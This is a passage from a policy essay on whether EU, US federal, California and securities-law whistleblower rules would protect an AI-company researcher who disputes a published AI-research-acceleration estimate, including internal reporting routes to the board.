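In the European Union, protection depends on whether the company has broken the AI Act. The EU's general rules against retaliation have covered reports of such breaches since August 2, 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People who work with a model's developer can report to the European Commission's AI Office through a secure tool, and should hear back within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

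The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Many companies comply by following a voluntary code, which lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. A company that deliberately understated that ability in its risk assessment could therefore be breaking the rules, but an honest difference of opinion would be much harder to report as a breach. The EU rules also protect people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities fail to act on a report. But they would mainly help a researcher at one of the company's European offices, not one in San Francisco.

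The AI Office gained the power to investigate and enforce these duties on the same day, though Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) notes that the office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Such discussions may be more useful than a fine when an estimate is disputed, because regulators could ask the company how it arrived at the figure.

The United States has no federal whistleblower law for AI employees. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792* recorded no progress beyond referral to a committee as of June 2026. That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass.

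The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths, so it is broader than SB 53. But it doesn't cover violations of state law, as Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) point out in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*. An employee who reported that her company had broken SB 53 by publishing a misleading figure could be protected in California but have no claim under the bill.

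Gitau and colleagues also object to the wording on failing to respond appropriately. An employee would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the company had handled it badly, and the company could point to almost any response in its defense. In our researcher's case, the company might say it had met to discuss her estimate and rejected it.

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Would it protect her if colleagues made an honest mistake? | Would it protect her if someone knowingly published a false figure? |
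|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Only if she has an eligible job and reports a catastrophic danger | Probably, if the figure concerns catastrophic risk or the company's framework |
| New York's general whistleblower law | In force | Only if she reports a danger to public health or safety | If the false figure broke a law |
| EU whistleblower rules | In force for AI Act breaches | Probably not | If the false figure breached the AI Act |
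| Federal AI whistleblower bill | Proposed | Only if the company mishandled a substantial and specific danger | If the false figure broke federal law |

### What a share listing adds

A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead investors about anything important to them, so an employee's complaint there doesn't have to involve a catastrophe to be protected. If the company expects to earn its money by using AI to improve AI, investors would probably want to know how well that is going and whether new safeguards could delay its products.

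In *Omnicare* (2015), a securities law case, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a share filing can mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. The ruling could help a researcher whose company told investors "less than 2x" when its own analysis found a higher figure plausible, though she would still have to show that the omission mattered to investors. Anthropic's August wording would be a poor test of this argument, because the company announced that it had met its threshold nine days before it sold any shares to the public.

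The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a supervisor or a federal agency. This protection generally starts when the share registration takes effect, so an Anthropic employee who complained in early November, after the first filing but before the sale, would have been in a weaker position than one who complained in December. The Dodd-Frank Act offers more money, but only to people who go to the SEC. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* notes that Dodd-Frank can cover AI employees when their company violates securities law.

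Dodd-Frank also provides the kind of reward that seems to have worked in healthcare. If a tip leads to penalties of more than $1 million, the tipster receives 10 to 30% of them. Suppose our researcher sees a 20% chance that reporting will cost her two years' pay, an expected loss of $200,000, and expects her stock to fall by 2.8%, or $280,000. Her total expected loss is $480,000. She would receive at least $2 million from a $20 million SEC penalty, so reporting would pay if she saw at least a 24% chance of that penalty. Reporting a violation of SB 53 to California would carry similar costs but no reward.

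The SEC also enforces Rule 21F-17, which bans agreements that stop people from contacting the agency. A company breaks the rule by imposing such an agreement, even if it never enforces it. Sayidali and colleagues report that the SEC brought a record number of these cases in fiscal year 2024, one of which led to an $18 million penalty. They want Congress to add a similar rule for AI, because employees often obey confidentiality agreements that no court would enforce. They also want the law to state explicitly that taking back equity counts as retaliation.

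### Can a complaint reach the board?

Our researcher would probably start inside the company. SB 53 requires large developers to give the employees it covers an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. The company must give the person who made a report monthly updates on its investigation, and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it.

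Anonymity protects an employee better when more people could have written the complaint. LawAI warns that companies can probably identify some anonymous complainants, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies to try. If 200 employees have read the private risk report, any of them could have written a complaint that quotes it, but the company will have a good idea who wrote a complaint describing a calculation that only four people worked on.

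The companies also have their own reporting procedures. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tells employees to report suspected violations through its Raising Concerns Policy, published in 2024. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy let staff anonymously notify the Responsible Scaling Officer, who would regularly update the board on substantial cases. But that officer and the chief executive approve the risk report that contains the acceleration figure, so an employee who disputes the figure would be complaining to one of the people who approve the report. Anthropic anticipated this problem and promised a route to the board for complaints about the officer's own conduct, but an employee who merely thinks the officer approved a bad estimate may not want to accuse anyone of misconduct.

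Even if the complaint reaches the board, most directors can't tell whether 1.9x or 2.3x is right. They could ask an outside evaluator to check, and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report. But SB 53 doesn't require the company to tell the Trust about complaints, and a quarterly summary could arrive after the company has released its next model.

An employee who disagrees with an honest estimate mostly needs a way to record her own without accusing anyone of breaking the law. A company could ask everyone who worked on the assessment for an estimate and publish the full range. Our researcher's 2.3x would then appear next to her colleagues' 1.9x.
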